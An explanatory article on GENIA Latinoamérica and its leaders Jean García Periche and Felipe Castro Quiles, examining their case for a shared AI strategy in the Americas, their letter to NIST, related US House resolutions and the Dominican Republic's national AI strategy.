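# Jean García Periche and GENIA Latinoamérica

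## The people and the organisation

GENIA Latinoamérica (GENIA) is a small organisation that wants Latin American countries to build and govern artificial intelligence together, rather than mostly import it as they do today. Jean García Periche, a policy adviser from the Dominican Republic, is its president. Felipe Castro Quiles, an education-technology entrepreneur in Florida, has signed on its behalf as chief executive.

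GENIA is of interest mainly because of its closeness to government. García Periche is credited in OGTIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (2023), the national AI strategy (ENIA) coordinated by the Dominican government's office for information and communication technologies. He also campaigns for a Latin American treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Most of the published information about GENIA comes from biographies, an essay and a letter by its two leaders, so much of it should be read as their own account.

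### National AI strategies

A national AI strategy is a government plan that sets goals, projects and responsibilities for developing, using and regulating AI. It is usually not a law. A ministry can publish one with little money behind it, and the next government can drop it without a vote. Like most such strategies, ENIA covers a broad range of subjects. López (2025), who coordinates it at OGTIC, lists human talent, technology development, regional collaboration, ethical governance, public AI infrastructure and business growth among them.

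Several Latin American countries had AI plans before the Dominican Republic launched its own in October 2023. Mexico published one in 2018, Colombia and Argentina in 2019, Uruguay in 2020 (for AI in digital government), and Brazil and Chile in 2021, when Peru also issued a draft. The Mexican and Argentine plans lapsed after changes of government. Brazil and Chile published new versions in 2024.

Each of these plans covered one country, and there was little work across borders. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, and UNESCO followed it with a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply it, which gave Latin American governments a first opportunity to coordinate. Researchers and technologists in the region also held talks of their own, but only a few because they lacked money. GENIA's proposal for a single regional strategy would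 address this lack of coordination.

### Jean García Periche

García Periche gives the fullest account of himself in a first-person profile on the website of the University of Oxford's Latin American Centre. He describes himself as president of GENIA and founder of E-Quality, a digital skills training centre that aims to improve education with AI. He lists his research interests as AI in global governance, regional integration in Latin America, and "the epistemology of transhumanism and virtual minds".

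The Org's *Jean García Periche*, a short profile on a website of company organisation charts, adds that he founded the Centro de Innovación Política, which promotes technological innovation and regulatory frameworks. It also says that he studied at Stanford and at Singularity University, a private training company in Silicon Valley, and that he consulted for the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (BCIE), a development bank, on "the region's first national AI strategy". This may well be right if "the region" means the bank's own territory, Central America and the Dominican Republic, but it cannot be right for Latin America as a whole, since Mexico's strategy was five years older than the Dominican one.

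His policy fellowships are easier to check, at least in part. The best documented is the Global Perspectives Responsible AI Fellowship, which Microsoft and the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, set up in 2023. Microsoft (2024) published his essay and biography in its series on the fellows, which confirms that he held the fellowship. The programme brought together people from fourteen countries, including the Dominican Republic. According to the Stimson Center, fellows took part in structured online discussions, received a stipend and recorded a final video, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI supported the project. Microsoft therefore backed a fellow whose essay warns Latin America against relying on imported AI. Its disclaimer on each essay makes the fellow solely responsible for accuracy, so what García Periche says about GENIA on Microsoft's site is still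 his own account.

AI Connect, the other fellowship he names prominently, was a grant programme of the US State Department's cyberspace bureau and the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. According to the Stimson Center, it aimed to help low- and middle-income countries take a fuller part in international discussion of responsible AI. Stimson's description does not list participants, so the evidence that García Periche took part is his own profile and The Org's. The claim is plausible because Julian Mueller-Kaler devised AI Connect at the Atlantic Council and later devised the Microsoft fellowship at Stimson, and a participant in one would have been an obvious candidate for the other. That connection also makes the two fellowships weaker as separate endorsements than they look on a CV.

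For the remaining posts there is only his word and The Org's summary. They include:

- global ambassador for AI4Gov, which he describes as a European Union network
- a seat at the Global AI Ethics Institute, on its executive board according to The Org
- a place on the advisory board of the International Group of Artificial Intelligence
- a past affiliation with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

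None of this is implausible either, but titles like "ambassador" and "affiliate" can mean anything from steady work to a name on a web page, and García Periche does not describe what he did in these roles.

### Felipe Castro Quiles

Castro Quiles came to AI from business and education. The Org's *Felipe Castro Quiles* lists a business degree and an MBA from the Universidad del Sagrado Corazón in Puerto Rico, then many short courses, including Stanford's certificate in machine learning in December 2017 and a deep-learning specialisation two months later. His main venture appears to be Emerging Rule, which applies AI to school education. eLearning Industry's *Felipe Castro Quiles* introduces him only as its director. He has also taken part in several programmes for young companies, including one from the chipmaker NVIDIA (June 2019) and one from HyperAccelerator (December 2020).

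Jean García Periche signed an official submission as chief executive of GENIA Latinoamérica, so his role there is better supported than most facts about the organisation. The submission, *Response to Request for Information*, is a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards.

It is less clear whether he still holds the post. Thinkers360's *Felipe Castro Quiles*, a profile on a site where consultants advertise their expertise, has entries as late as June 2026. It calls him founder and chief executive of "GENIA Americas Corporation", in Jacksonville, Florida, and gives 2026 as the company's founding year. His biography includes Emerging Rule, two further companies called RaceFor.AI and HUBVERY, and the LATAM 4.0 project, but not GENIA Latinoamérica. The new company could be a successor, a sister firm or a new venture with a similar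 name. The profile doesn't explain how the two are related, and it would be a mistake to credit the older organisation with the newer one's work.

### Founding and legal form

The public record does not include GENIA's founding year, a full list of its founders, its place of registration, any funders or its staff numbers, though a few of these details can be narrowed down.

GENIA existed by 11 October 2023, when the Dominican news report *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (En Segundos, 2023) quoted García Periche as its president. Microsoft's biography describes him as "co-founder and President". His Oxford profile has only "President", although in the next sentence he calls himself the founder of E-Quality. The omission may just be loose drafting. Castro Quiles seems the most likely other co-founder, although he claims that title for LATAM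 4.0 and not for GENIA Latinoamérica.

The legal form is better attested. In the NIST letter Castro Quiles writes on behalf of "GENIA Latinoamerica, P.B.C", and The Org also describes GENIA as a public benefit corporation, a US form of company that may make profits but commits itself to a stated public purpose. In outline, Delaware's law, the best-known version, requires the company to write one or more specific public benefits into its founding certificate. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. At least every two years the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted that benefit. Only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, which excludes outsiders, including the people the company exists to help.

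A public benefit corporation is easy to confuse with a charity, but it has to disclose less. Most US charities file an annual tax return that the public can read, with their income, spending and senior officers' pay. A privately held public benefit corporation doesn't have to. In Delaware it can even limit the report on its public purpose to shareholders, though some other states require companies to publish one. GENIA's silence about its finances is therefore normal for a company of its type and not a sign of wrongdoing, but it leaves unclear whether GENIA's money comes from grants, consulting fees or its founders, or whether it has much money at all. Its legal form doesn't indicate its size either, since Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, is also a public benefit corporation.

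The form also makes GENIA a US company, despite its name. In the letter from GENIA Latinoamérica, Castro Quiles accordingly calls the United States "our nation" and Latin American countries "regional partners".

### The NASA Ames connection

In his Oxford profile, García Periche describes GENIA as "incubated at NASA Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley". The evidence suggests a more modest connection than this phrase may imply. Ames is a federal research laboratory, so a reader could easily conclude that NASA selected, funded or vouched for GENIA.

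The most likely origin is an entry in Castro Quiles's career history on The Org, which lists "the Ventures Incubator at NASA Ames Research Center from Singularity University" for September 2018. An incubator is a programme that helps founders turn an idea into a company, typically with training, mentors and introductions to investors. Singularity University ran this one itself. When it announced its SU Ventures arm in September 2017, it said it picked mentors and advisory boards for the founders from a network, and a second incubator class was already under way.

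Singularity University was not part of NASA. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008, and in January 2019 it described itself as a certified benefit corporation with headquarters at NASA Research Park, land at Ames that NASA leases to universities and companies. NASA therefore appears to have been the landlord of the firm that ran the incubator. This is consistent with Castro Quiles's Thinkers360 profile, where he calls himself a fellow of "Singularity University at NASA Ames", using "at NASA Ames" to give the location.

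The entry is about Castro Quiles, not GENIA, and he had other ventures that he could have taken to the incubator. If GENIA began after 2018, the programme incubated a founder or an early idea rather than the organisation. García Periche may also mean a different programme, as he too lists studies at Singularity University. The evidence indicates that at least one of GENIA's leaders attended a private company's course on NASA-owned land. There is no sign of NASA funding or endorsement, and "incubated at NASA Ames" should not count as evidence of either.

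### Programmes, reports and events

García Periche and Castro Quiles describe GENIA as a platform for research and development. The activities that carry its name are nearly all advocacy:

- LATAM 4.0 is a planned coalition of governments, companies, universities and civil society groups to build a Latin American AI ecosystem. In his essay for Microsoft, published in January 2024, García Periche wrote that GENIA had launched it and named the Presidency of the Dominican Republic as a partner. He added that GENIA was working with "several governments" to expand it, without saying which. Castro Quiles mentions a feature on the project in *The Atlantic* "in partnership with Google", wording that probably means sponsored content.
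- GENIA backed the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 649* (2023), which Representative Adriano Espaillat introduced on 8 August 2023 to call for US leadership of a regional AI strategy in the Americas. The House referred it to committee. A resolution with the same title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 836* (2025), followed in October 2025. García Periche and Castro Quiles both cite the 2023 text with approval, but neither says whether GENIA helped to write it or simply agreed with it.
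- The letter to NIST answers a call for comments on a plan for international AI standards, which the agency opened in December 2023. It had no partner. The output is the letter itself, which NIST put online.
- García Periche spoke for GENIA in press coverage of the ENIA launch in October 2023. The government ran that event.

The list includes only one programme, LATAM 4.0, and no report or conference of GENIA's own. The leaders' profiles don't mention a model, dataset or research paper from GENIA either, which is odd for a research platform. Castro Quiles has published a 2025 book on mindsets and leadership and a working paper on the same theme, but both are personal projects.

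García Periche's other work also needs to be separated from GENIA's. E-Quality and the Centro de Innovación Política are his own ventures. He describes the weapons treaty campaign, "IA por la Vida" (AI for Life), as an initiative he leads, and does not name GENIA as its host. The consultancy for BCIE is the hardest to attribute. The Org lists it as a job he held himself, but the Dominican press presented him at the launch of ENIA as the president of GENIA, so the same work can look like either his own contract or GENIA's achievement.

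## The case for a shared AI strategy in the Americas

The Org gives GENIA's mission as integrating Latin America into the global development of AI. Its leaders argue for this in several places, including the letter to NIST that Castro Quiles signed for GENIA Latinoamérica, and the argument amounts to this:

1. Companies outside Latin America build most AI systems, and those systems represent the region's people poorly.
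2. If a wider range of people helped to build and govern AI, it would be fairer and would also bring economic growth.
3. The countries of the Americas therefore need a common AI strategy.

The letter gives almost no evidence for these claims. Other research supports the claim about poor representation well, though less of that research concerns Latin America than one might expect. The letter asserts the claims about growth and a common strategy without evidence.

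### How far the evidence goes

The letter's only statistic is a Pew Research Center projection that Hispanics will make up 29% of the US population by 2050. Pew published that figure in 2008, and its 2015 projection was lower, at 24% by 2065. Both projections suggest that AI companies will have many Hispanic users in the United States, but they don't show that AI serves those users badly, and they don't cover people in Latin America.

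Better evidence comes from Adriano Espaillat, the congressman whose resolution GENIA backs. He wrote an op-ed in early 2024 with Rose Pierre-Louis, who runs a poverty research institute at New York University. The op-ed, which NYU McSilver reprinted as *Rep. Espaillat and Pierre-Louis outline "regional strategy for ethical AI"*, cites a test of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified fewer than 1% of light-skinned men but up to 35% of darker-skinned women. These figures match *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The study is strong evidence that a system can work well on average and still fail one group, though it included no Latin American parliaments.

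When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, all three companies from the original study had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, Microsoft from about 21% to under 2%. Bad publicity seems to have been a major reason. Poor representation is a real problem, but these results complicate GENIA's conclusion because they show that companies can sometimes fix it without a regional strategy.

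A more relevant test for Latin America would compare how well current models handle Guaraní or Dominican Spanish, for example, with how well they handle US English. The letter doesn't include such a comparison. In a blog post, the Inter-American Development Bank makes a complaint similar to GENIA's, that the usual way of thinking about AI comes from the northern hemisphere and doesn't reflect conditions in Latin America and the Caribbean. But the bank also writes that there is little information on the real state of AI in the region, which limits how strongly anyone can make this argument.

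Castro Quiles writes that inclusion would create new industries and jobs, but gives no figure or example. At the ENIA launch, an executive of the regional development bank CAF projected that the Latin American AI market would generate $500 billion by 2030, according to En Segundos. But that is a forecast of market size, and if foreign firms make most of the products, much of the money will leave the region. AI can also become fairer without bringing growth to the region. For example, a company in California could buy better Spanish-language data and make its model fairer to Dominicans without creating a job in Santo Domingo.

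There are decent reasons for a common strategy: large models are expensive to train, most of the region speaks Spanish or Portuguese, and a bloc can bargain for better terms than a small country. Castro Quiles doesn't give these reasons in the letter. He argues directly from the value of diversity to the need for regional partners, although national strategies might deliver diversity too.

### The letter to NIST

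NIST held its consultation under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Technical standards are agreed definitions, tests and procedures, so a useful response would normally propose some. Castro Quiles's proposals are much more general:

- On terminology, he asks for inclusive language that reflects the diversity of the United States, and for wording that supports a regional strategy. Standards bodies usually mean something else by terminology, namely agreed definitions of words like "bias" or "model", and he doesn't propose any.
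- On data, he wants guidelines that respect cultural nuance, and processing systems that use machine learning to recognise cultural differences and adapt to them. He doesn't name a dataset or a measure of fairness, so nobody could check whether a system met the guidelines.
- On governance, he wants community representatives involved alongside governments, companies and universities, with special attention to underserved groups. He doesn't explain who would choose the representatives or what they could decide.
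- On regional partners, he argues that including them would promote growth. He also wants them to help shape data practices, with the State Department as the channel.
- On costs, he gives no estimate. The passage under that heading is mostly about the benefits of tailoring AI to minority communities.

Biden's order also suggested verification and risk management as subjects for the standards plan. Castro Quiles doesn't discuss how to verify a system, and on risk he mainly supports standards that match NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

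Public consultations attract plenty of letters this general, and writing one is an easy way for a small organisation to put its cause in front of an agency. The letter works better as a statement of values than as technical advice. Its most memorable line is "AI for All is AI by All", which Castro Quiles introduces with "As I often say", so the slogan is his and not García Periche's. It is catchy but too strong, because people benefit from plenty of technology that they had no part in making.

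President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind NIST's plan, but it didn't cut the consultation short because NIST had already published the plan in July 2024.

### House Resolutions 649 and 836

In the letter, Castro Quiles cites House Resolution 649 and uses some of the same language. In both texts, the variety of peoples and outlooks in the Western Hemisphere "sets it apart as a prime resource" for AI. He probably copied the phrase from the resolution, which is several months older. The resolution doesn't mention GENIA, and the shared wording is not evidence that GENIA helped to draft it.

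Espaillat, a Dominican-born Democrat from New York, wrote the resolution largely as a measure against bias. In the text that he submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives, the House would praise the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of five principles from the Biden White House. It would declare safe and inclusive AI in the hemisphere a priority for US policy, and give the same status to a ratified agreement on automated systems. It would urge a regional AI strategy, and call on the US government to:

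- use money from its development agencies for AI research, education, training and infrastructure across the hemisphere
- support common ethical frameworks, standards and regulations
- cooperate more with the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank.

The text has no budget or deadline, and leaves open who would write the strategy.

None of this would bind the government, even if the resolution passed. A simple House resolution, marked "H. Res.", needs only the House's approval. It never goes to the Senate or the president, so it cannot become law. The House uses such resolutions to set its own rules and express opinions. Espaillat and Pierre-Louis therefore overstate the resolution's effect when they write in their op-ed that it "will develop and implement" a regional strategy.

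The resolution has not come close to passing. The 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HR836* (2025) lists Espaillat as the only sponsor of its successor, H. Res. 836, and as of September 2026 it showed no action after the referral to the Foreign Affairs and Science committees. H. Res. 836 will lapse too, on 3 January 2027, unless the House adopts it first, which seems very unlikely because its only sponsor is in the minority party. The 2023 request for development money has also become harder to meet, because the US government closed USAID, its main aid agency, in July 2025.

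In his preamble, Espaillat expresses conflicting aims for the role of the United States. He wants to ensure that "no individual country dominates AI", but he also wants continued US leadership in technology. His definition of "digital colonialism" hides some of this conflict because it covers only cases in which a few nations outside the hemisphere develop and control most of the AI that people in the hemisphere use. Under that definition, Chinese dominance would be colonial but American dominance would not, a distinction that many Latin Americans would reject.

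### García Periche on geopolitics and risk

García Periche has discussed AI as a matter of power as well as fairness. At the ENIA launch in October 2023, he said that AI had become a geopolitical matter, crucial to defining the rules of the world order this century, and that people should therefore see the Dominican Republic as a key player in the region. En Segundos paraphrased him, so the wording may be the reporter's.

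The remark is closer to ENIA's aim of technological sovereignty than to the letter to NIST. García Periche presents a Latin American country as a player in its own right, while Castro Quiles presents the region as a partner that would make the United States stronger. This difference is not good evidence of a split between the two men, because García Periche was speaking at a Dominican government event and Castro Quiles was writing to a US agency. García Periche has also held a fellowship backed by Microsoft, a US company.

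His views on the risks of advanced AI are less clear. The closest he comes to stating them is the principle behind his weapons campaign, which he gives in his University of Oxford profile: "no machine should have the final decision about who lives or dies." This principle concerns which decisions people should keep for themselves, so it applies to a crude armed drone as much as to a very capable system and doesn't depend on any forecast of how capable AI will become. His research interest in transhumanism and "virtual minds" suggests that he also thinks about more speculative questions, but the profile doesn't give his conclusions. It would be guesswork to say whether he expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe or dismisses the idea.

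### Alignment with Washington, or with nobody

Castro Quiles tells NIST that working with partners in the hemisphere can put "US influence at the forefront of AI innovation" and keep AI development in line with "Western values". This argument is hard to reconcile with the growing view that Latin America should side with neither the United States nor China.

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, made the case for a shared AI strategy in the Americas in *Latin America’s Opportunity in the AI Race*, published in Americas Quarterly in August 2025. The United States and China had both released AI plans the month before. The US government said it would seek "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI. China called AI a global public good and promised developing countries shared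 infrastructure and a voice through the United Nations. Levy Yeyati describes the Chinese offer more warmly, but he warns that adopting it wholesale might only replace one dependence with another.

García Periche recommends "digital non-alignment", in which governments use both American and Chinese technology but keep control of the parts that matter most to them. The term refers to the Cold War movement whose members dealt with both blocs without joining either. He cites Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile and 15 other countries launched in February 2026, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026). He says regional institutions control its training data and evaluation, while its infrastructure combines services from Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei. He also cites Brazil's four-year, $4 billion AI plan, which supports domestic models and computing power.

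Levy Yeyati wants countries to do this together, because a government that negotiates alone is easier to push into an exclusive deal. Shared standards would let them change suppliers, joint purchasing would give them more bargaining power, and a research consortium would spread the costs. This is a better argument for a regional strategy than the one in GENIA's letter, because it explains what each country gains by cooperating.

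The plan has practical problems. Levy Yeyati concedes that Mexico has little room for manoeuvre because it shares a 2,000-mile border with the US and its factories rely on Chinese suppliers. He suggests the Pacific Alliance as a possible home for common rules and Brazil as the anchor of regional cooperation, but Brazil is not a member of the alliance. Having two foreign suppliers protects a country only if it can move its systems from one to the other.

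Academic writers disagree about how much room the region has to act independently. Benedikter and Cruz Infante (2026), in *AI in Latin America*, write that "active non-alignment" is gaining ground and gives governments a chance to shape AI rules to their own societies. They reviewed policy reports, academic literature and press coverage, which are better evidence of what institutions want than of what they have achieved. Malacalza (2025), in *A propósito de las cruzadas tecnológicas en América Latina*, is more pessimistic, arguing that the digital utopias promoted by Silicon Valley and Shenzhen conceal bids for dominance. He describes a "stratified dependence" that runs through 5G networks, surveillance and technical standards. He also finds that the region's elites respond differently to the rivalry between the United States and China, from balancing between the two powers to taking authoritarian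 or extremist positions. If so, a common front would be difficult to form even without outside pressure.

In *The Battle for Latin America's AI Future*, also published by Americas Quarterly, two experts advise Washington to displace Chinese technology in the region by providing credible alternatives. The language of GENIA's letter is closer to this position, though it is milder and doesn't mention China.

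GENIA's best reply is that the letter is addressed to NIST, a US agency, and anyone who wants NIST's attention has to explain what the United States would gain. Castro Quiles asks for a part in shaping standards, which a non-aligned country should want too. Brazil, for example, runs much of its digital infrastructure on US cloud services, so American standards will affect Brazilians whether or not Brazil helps to write them. He doesn't ask Latin American countries to refuse Chinese products, and a government that contributes to US standards work can still buy equipment from Huawei.

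GENIA could also point out that regional cooperation appeals to people who aren't choosing a side. Meridian International Center's *AI Horizons* (2026), the organisers' summary of a May 2026 roundtable in Washington, reports that participants from diplomacy, technology, academia and business repeatedly cited regional cooperation as a key to sustained growth. They were only one group of invited guests, but their views suggest that the idea has supporters well beyond GENIA.

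This reply is convincing if Latin American countries first agree on what they want and then take it to Washington. The letter and the resolution instead have the State Department bring in the partners and the United States champion the strategy. The US government has also become less receptive. Castro Quiles offered inclusion as a route to US influence when the White House valued both. In its July 2025 plan, the Trump administration kept the goal of influence but directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, which GENIA had cited in support of its case. For now, an organisation that wants a common strategy probably has better prospects with Latin American governments than with the US one.

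## The Dominican AI strategy and the LATAM 4.0 project

GENIA came closest to shaping policy in the Dominican Republic. In its national AI strategy, ENIA, the government committed to a regional strategy and adopted LATAM 4.0 as one of its own projects. The document's credits list García Periche. ENIA has remained government policy, but there is little sign that the government has acted on its most ambitious regional plans.

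### How the government made ENIA

In May 2022, President Luis Abinader approved the National Innovation Policy 2030, which required the government to write an AI strategy. According to OGTIC, two development banks helped with the strategy, CAF by advising on method and BCIE by hiring an expert in AI policy.

The government held working sessions in June 2023 and opened an online public consultation in July. OGTIC writes that hundreds of people from ministries, companies, universities and NGOs took part, and that a consensus emerged. It doesn't list the proposals it accepted or rejected, so it's hard to tell how much the public changed the strategy. Senior officials also discussed the strategy at a "high-level table" with both houses of Congress, the Supreme Court and the central bank. OGTIC says the table included twenty institutions but names nineteen.

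UNESCO was assessing the country's readiness for AI at the same time. *Estado del Ecosistema de IA en República Dominicana*, by its consultant José Guridi, compared the findings with a draft of ENIA. Guridi found no clear push to discuss an AI-specific law, and he warned that the planned code of ethics would need enforcement to be more than a declaration. He also noted that the draft had no plan for the infrastructure gap between urban and rural areas. About 49% of urban households had internet access, compared with 31% of rural ones.

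Abinader launched ENIA on 11 October 2023 and signed Decree 498-23 the same day. In it, Abinader (2023) approved the strategy and its action plan through 2030. He put the Cabinet for Innovation and Digital Development, which he had created that July, in charge of carrying them out, and required every executive agency to coordinate its AI projects with the Cabinet. A decree doesn't need a vote in Congress, so a later president could withdraw ENIA as quickly as Abinader adopted it. Guridi had advised the government to seek cross-party support to guard against this.

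### García Periche's part in it

In the credits, OGTIC lists García Periche as president of GENIA Latinoamérica and consultant to BCIE. He appears under the heading for "technical content" and "technical support" with more than ten other people, including Bartolomé Pujals, then head of OGTIC, and Melissa Muñoz Suro, its director of innovation. Other headings cover coordination, review, editing and design. OGTIC doesn't credit anyone as the author.

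García Periche may have done more than his place in a long list suggests. Guridi mentions asking a single "consultant in charge of developing ENIA" for background on Dominican law, but doesn't name this person. It was probably García Periche, since BCIE hired its consultant for expertise in AI policy, while CAF helped with method. Even if he was in charge of the draft, officials reviewed and edited it, and it had to fit two earlier government policies, so ENIA was not his work alone.

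### The four pillars

ENIA has three main pillars and a fourth, regional one that cuts across them. The three main pillars, as OGTIC describes them, are:

- Smart government, which covers both the state's use of AI and the rules for it. The plans include chatbots for public services, systems that look for fraud in public contracts, a data department in each institution, a code of ethics and a stronger data protection law. By 2030, 70% of ministries and other main state bodies should be using AI.
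- A talent hub called #YoSoyFuturoRD, a coalition of companies, universities, public agencies and civil society groups that would train people and run research laboratories and start-up incubators. It would certify 10,000 students in basic AI skills. The main public university would also open a master's degree in AI by 2025.
- A data hub with graphics processors, supercomputers and storage. It would serve Dominican researchers and companies and also sell storage and processing to the rest of Latin America.

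The data hub is the main instrument for technological sovereignty, which OGTIC defines as the ability to develop and control technology without depending too heavily on other countries or foreign companies. OGTIC also warns of "digital colonisation", in which large technology companies take and analyse people's data and give them little in return. Unlike the definition in Espaillat's resolution, OGTIC's definition makes no exception for American companies.

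The Dominican Republic was starting with little AI research or computing infrastructure. Guridi cites Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which counted 68 AI papers from the country between 2014 and 2023 and an average of about ten active authors a year. He found no AI patents, and the industry directories he checked listed only one data centre. A country with enough money can build a computing centre without a strong research community, but it would then need customers. OGTIC doesn't explain why a Colombian or Panamanian company would buy computing from Santo Domingo rather than from Amazon or Microsoft.

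The action plan is also uneven. Almost half of the 55 initiatives it lists (OGTIC gives the number as 50) concern smart government, while the data hub, probably the most expensive project in ENIA, has a single entry.

### LATAM 4.0, CLIC and the other regional plans

The regional pillar is the part of ENIA closest to GENIA's cause. OGTIC argues that the Dominican Republic can build up its AI industry and protect human rights only by working with its neighbours. This is a reasonable argument, at least about industry, because a country of about 11 million people has a small home market.

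LATAM 4.0 comes first, as objective 7.1.1. The Dominican government would form this coalition to run joint science and technology projects and promote exports of "Industry 4.0", meaning production that relies on automation, connected machines and data analysis. Its largest task would be to form an alliance of Latin American countries to carry out a regional AI strategy. OGTIC schedules the project for 2023 to 2030 but doesn't say how countries would join, what they would pay or who would draft the strategy.

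Objective 7.1.2 is the Consejo Latinoamericano de Innovación y Conocimiento (CLIC), which OGTIC presents as Latin America's first international agency for AI research and development. It would organise joint research and help countries make their systems compatible. The Dominican foreign ministry was to create CLIC in 2024. Half of all Latin American countries were to join by 2025, three quarters by 2027 and all of them by 2030, but the targets for joint research through CLIC were only one project by 2025 and ten by 2030. OGTIC does not provide for a founding agreement, a budget or a headquarters, which an international agency normally needs.

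The government also planned to run shared data repositories from 2024 to 2030. Countries would pool disease data to detect outbreaks early and climate data to see trends that cross borders. OGTIC also wants to use the repositories to make migration control more efficient. That is the most sensitive use, because shared records could expose migrants to detention or deportation, and OGTIC proposes no safeguards specific to it.

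The last major item, due between 2023 and 2025, is an agreement in the Americas to defend democratic values in AI. The government would pursue it with allies such as the Alliance for Development in Democracy, a small group of Latin American governments that includes Costa Rica and Panama. The agreement would promote inclusion and diversity in how people design and use AI, which is also the main theme of GENIA's letter to NIST.

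OGTIC's aim of integrating with countries that share the Dominican Republic's democratic values doesn't fit well with CLIC, which would include Cuba and Nicaragua if every Latin American country joined. The drafting is loose elsewhere too. In its overview of the pillars, OGTIC describes the regional pillar as a way to ensure that no part of the Dominican Republic falls behind, which is a different policy.

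The idea of a regional strategy could have come from a source other than GENIA. A study by CAF and the OECD, which OGTIC quotes, had already recommended that Latin American governments explore a joint AI strategy for the public sector, and CAF was also advising on ENIA.

### The memorandum with GENIA

The Ministry of the Presidency, OGTIC and GENIA signed a memorandum to create LATAM 4.0. The memorandum is GENIA's most direct tie to a government and helps explain why García Periche presents LATAM 4.0 as GENIA's project, with the Presidency as a partner. ENIA, OGTIC's AI strategy, says instead that the Dominican government will form the coalition. The action plan gives the lead to the innovation cabinet, involves the foreign ministry, and lists no role for GENIA.

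Memoranda like this usually record an intention to work together and rarely commit anyone to spend money. The agreement doesn't appear in ENIA or Decree 498-23, so neither document shows what GENIA agreed to do or whether it would receive funds.

García Periche was both BCIE's consultant on the strategy and president of the organisation that signed the memorandum. OGTIC listed both positions together in the credits, without comment.

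### Superintelligence and the call for a pause

ENIA's introduction has a short passage on advanced AI, which is unusual for a plan mostly about public services and training. OGTIC describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in every cognitive activity and could bring unprecedented changes to human civilisation. OGTIC adds that large companies and several governments are investing to achieve it, and that a growing number of experts and futurists think it could emerge by the end of the 2020s.

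It then discusses the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published in March 2023. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. OGTIC reports the request without endorsing or rejecting it, and concludes that countries should cooperate on ethical and inclusive standards and that developers should avoid bias. Those are sensible aims, but they wouldn't do much about a system that people could no longer control. None of the initiatives in the action plan deals with that risk.

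The passage also contains a mistake. OGTIC cites an Oxford study for the claim that 50% of AI experts expect superintelligence by 2040 and 90% expect it by 2075. The dates match a well-known survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, with 170 respondents, but OGTIC misreports it in two ways:

1. The dates are for "high-level machine intelligence", which Müller and Bostrom defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. This is a much lower bar than surpassing people at everything. They asked about superintelligence separately, and the median respondent gave a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.
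2. The percentages are probabilities and not shares of experts. Each respondent named the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and then the year for 90%. The median answers were 2040 and 2075.

A correct summary is that the median expert thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2040, with superintelligence probably following over the next few decades. OGTIC may have taken the figures from a secondary source, since its reference list includes a web article on expert predictions but not the survey itself. Also in the introductory pages, the minister of the presidency, Joel Santos, says the consultancy PwC projected that AI could add up to 16% to world GDP by 2030, but PwC's figure was 14%.

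It isn't known who wrote the superintelligence passage, and García Periche's interest in transhumanism is too little to credit him with it.

### Was it the first in the region?

In his foreword to ENIA, Abinader calls the Dominican Republic the first country in Central America to launch an AI strategy. Others have extended the claim to the Caribbean. Both claims seem to be right, although the Dominican Republic is geographically in the Caribbean rather than Central America.

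The claim is fair for both Central America and the Caribbean. The Dominican Republic is on a Caribbean island and counts as Central American only politically, as a member of the Central American Integration System. Costa Rica published its strategy in October 2024, a year after ENIA, and Cuba's government approved one in 2024. UNESCO had sponsored an AI policy roadmap for the Caribbean in 2021, but that was advice to several countries, not a national strategy.

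### What had happened by late 2026

ENIA has at least outlasted some of its predecessors. OGTIC still had an official coordinating it in 2025. Abinader began a second term in August 2024, so the strategy did not face the kind of change of government that ended the Mexican and Argentine plans. Guridi also cites CiudadanIA, a programme that came after his assessment, as a sign of progress.

Evidence for the two hubs is weaker. OGTIC's undated public guide, *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, describes the talent hub in one chapter as something the government will create and in another as a coalition that already exists. Its account of the hub includes no list of members and no count of students towards the target of 10,000. The guide also describes the data hub as still to come, although the action plan had scheduled it for 2023 to 2025. Because the guide is for the general public,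 it may leave out some work, but OGTIC would probably have mentioned a working supercomputing centre.

Ordinary education policy has provided some of the groundwork. In the Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *Discurso Presidente Rendición de Cuentas ante la Asamblea Nacional* (2025), Abinader reported that the government had connected 4,500 schools to broadband, distributed robotics equipment worth 531 million pesos and trained 4,501 teachers. This should help a country that wants more AI specialists, but he presented it as school policy, and robotics equipment is not equivalent to the AI courses in ENIA. He also said the government was working on a national semiconductor strategy, which would need many of the same engineers.

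ENIA's largest gap is funding, as it never had a budget. In Decree 498-23, Abinader told the budget office to take the steps needed to fund ENIA's priority projects in each year's budget bill, but he set no amount. Guridi found no budget allocations in the draft, only the innovation policy's goal of raising research and development spending to 1% of GDP by 2030. The government put that spending at 0.086% of GDP at the time, so its share would have to rise almost twelvefold. In the published version, OGTIC lists an innovation fund, private investors and development bank loans as funding sources but gives no total.

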